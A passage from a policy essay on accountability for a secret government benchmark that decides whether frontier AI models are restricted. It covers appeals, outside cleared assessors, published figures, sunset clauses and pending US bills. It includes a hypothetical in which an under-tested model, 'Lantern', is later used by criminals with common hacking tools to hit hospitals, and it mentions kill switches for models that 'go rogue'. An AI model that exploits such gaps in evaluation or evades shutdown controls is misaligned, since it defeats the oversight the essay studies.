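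The government could model the appeal on the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which President Clinton set up in 1995. People can appeal to this panel when an agency refuses to declassify a document they asked for. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the intelligence director's office and the White House security staff. Although most of them represent bodies that keep secrets themselves, in its first two decades the panel released at least part of most documents that reached it. This suggests that officials are willing to overrule another agency's claims of secrecy when asked. But appeals to the panel can take years, and a frontier model may be out of date in months, so an AI panel would need a deadline too.

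### Outsiders with clearances

A developer appeals only when the government has been too strict, so someone else has to check the tests for cases where it was too lenient. The Federation of American Scientists would give this job to federally funded research and development centers, which are private, nonprofit organisations that work mainly for the government. It suggests four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They have secure buildings and staff who know both AI and hacking. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine the security of cloud services for government use.

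These centres would be independent of the developers but less so of the NSA. The federation proposes that the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, choose them. The NSA sponsors one of the federation's four candidates, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. An assessor may be slow to tell its main customer it is wrong, for fear of losing the work. A simple improvement would be to let Congress or the Government Accountability Office choose the centre and receive its report.

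In *When the Guardrails Come Off*, Ryan (2026) asks legislators to create independent technical review bodies with security clearances. The paper is about military contracts, and whether AI companies' promised safeguards work once the armed forces use their models in secret. His worry that secret verification replaces public accountability with "executive trust" applies equally to secret tests.

The closest precedent comes from the special court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance. Until 2015 its judges normally heard only from the government. Congress then created a panel of outside lawyers with security clearances, whom the judges can ask to argue the other side. In 2018 the court, after hearing from some of them, found that the FBI's rules for searching Americans' messages were inadequate. An appeals court largely agreed, and the FBI changed the rules. But the judges usually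 decide when to invite these lawyers, and they did not invite any when the FBI applied to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. An inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. An outside assessor of AI tests should therefore see every case, including those that look routine.

### Public figures and published criteria

De Mooy proposes that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. It would also give Congress an unclassified summary and announce promptly when it restricted a model. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would send the programme back to Congress for renewal.

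The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States already publishes a yearly report with the number of filings, investigations and withdrawals. The report rarely explains individual cases, but it lets lawyers and legislators see, for instance, how often companies withdraw and refile to restart the review period. Totals hide individual deals among hundreds of investments, but they would hide less for AI because there are so few frontier models. If the NSA reviewed eight models in a year and reported that it had restricted one, everybody in the industry would know which. That would bother developers more than it would harm national security, so it is a weak reason to publish nothing.

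The federation also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A small water company could then show that it ran essential services and ask why it had no access. This safeguard has the smallest downside, because publishing the criteria reveals nothing about the test.

### An end date

Congress could also set the programme to expire unless members vote to renew it. Such a deadline forced a decision about the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The legal authority for the collection expired on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress passed a law that ended the bulk programme. Members who wanted that law to keep other surveillance powers had to accept changes.

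Expiry dates fail when the executive has another power to fall back on. The old export control statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept its controls in force under emergency powers until Congress replaced it in 2018. No statute sets up the NSA's benchmark, so Congress would have to pass one with an expiry date. It would also have to bar officials from continuing the benchmark by executive order after that date.

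### The bills before Congress

In December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ most in who tests the models and what happens if the government does nothing.

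Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on private testing organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, also relies on independent organisations but requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under MONITOR, an official can therefore keep a model off the market by not answering, the reverse of De Mooy's automatic release.

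The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals but criticise its timing, because the emergency powers would begin almost at once while most of the rest would take 18 months. Until then, officials could stop models without most of the system meant to inform that decision. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process" but does not describe a way to appeal.

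The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill and went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Lori Trahan has since revised it without her original Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. The July version contains several of the safeguards above. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", roughly a present or impending danger of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and what would end it.

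The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order, plus a report twice a year. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether the private testers were independent of the AI industry. If this had been law in June, Lutnick would have had to give Anthropic reasons for the order, and Congress would have received a copy without asking.

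The July bill would also bar federal officials from restricting a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk in any other way, presumably to stop the government from choosing a law with fewer safeguards. But the June letter cited foreign military intelligence, not catastrophe, so a future Secretary might use export law again by describing the danger differently. The summary does not mention the NSA's benchmark. If Congress left the benchmark unchanged, the director could keep labelling models in secret while Commerce ran a more open system.

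The July bill's publication rules mostly apply to companies. Large developers would publish their safety plans and redacted audits, and every frontier developer would publish a report with each new model. This would make companies answer to the government and the public, but the bill includes much less about publishing the government's own judgments.

Other members want to let a department that does more security work stop a model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go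 rogue". Any of these bills that doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress.

### One model under two systems

Suppose a company called Calder submits a finished model called Lantern to the present review. NSA testers ask Lantern to break into a simulated company network but give it no hacking tools, and it fails. The NSA's director decides that Lantern isn't covered, and Calder puts it on sale. Customers soon connect it to ordinary security-testing software that anyone can download. With these tools, Lantern can get into most company networks in an afternoon, and a criminal gang uses it to lock the computers of a dozen hospitals.

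Before the release, the testers had the best chance of noticing the mistake. Calder's engineers might have known that Lantern did better with tools, but the company had little to gain by pointing this out. The NSA's inspector general or an intelligence committee could have found the problem in the test records if either had thought to look. After the attack, the hospitals know that criminals used Lantern but don't know that the NSA tested it. The NSA may work out what went wrong and improve the test, but nobody outside government will learn that there was a mistake.

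Now suppose the safeguards are in place. The public threshold covers any model that can break into a defended company network using widely available tools. The testers make the same mistake and test Lantern without tools. In the second week, an assessor from an outside research centre reads the test record, asks why Lantern had no tools, and reruns the test with them. Lantern breaks in, and the director designates it. Banks and hospitals among the trusted partners get the model before everyone else, so they have time to fix their systems.

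The assessor might miss the mistake as well. Lantern then goes on sale with a short written decision saying that it did not meet the threshold. A private security firm tests it with ordinary tools, finds that it clearly does meet the threshold, and publishes the result. The intelligence committee can then ask the NSA's director to explain the difference. This may come too late for some of the hospitals, but outsiders have noticed the error and know whom to ask about it. The yearly figures would not have revealed the error, because Lantern would be counted among the models that passed.

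Calder would have strong reason to object to the opposite mistake, in which Lantern scored far too well because it had seen some of the test questions during training. But under the present system, Calder might never learn why the score was so high. It could complain to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, but one of the two people who run it is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. With the safeguards, Calder would receive written reasons and could ask an appeal panel to order a new test with fresh questions. To hold the model back for more than 30 days, the government would have to name the law that allowed it.

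### Delay and leaks

The Federation of American Scientists admits that an outside assessor would take extra time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the research centres already have the staff, buildings and contracts. If the assessor worked alongside the NSA's testers, the second test of Lantern might fit within the 30 days. An appeal could add weeks. Calder would lose sales during that time, and a hospital that wanted to use the model to find its own weak spots would have to wait.

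Leaks are a more serious drawback. Every assessor and panel member who sees the test is another person who could talk or whose computer a spy could break into. Written reasons can also help attackers. If the government published that it had tested Lantern without tools, criminals would know to try giving it tools. If it announced that it had restricted a model for its hacking skill, foreign spies would know which company to steal from. The government could reduce these risks by giving the full reasons only to the developer and the committees at first, and publishing more once the developer had fixed the problem. But the delay would keep outside experts from checking the decision while it still mattered.
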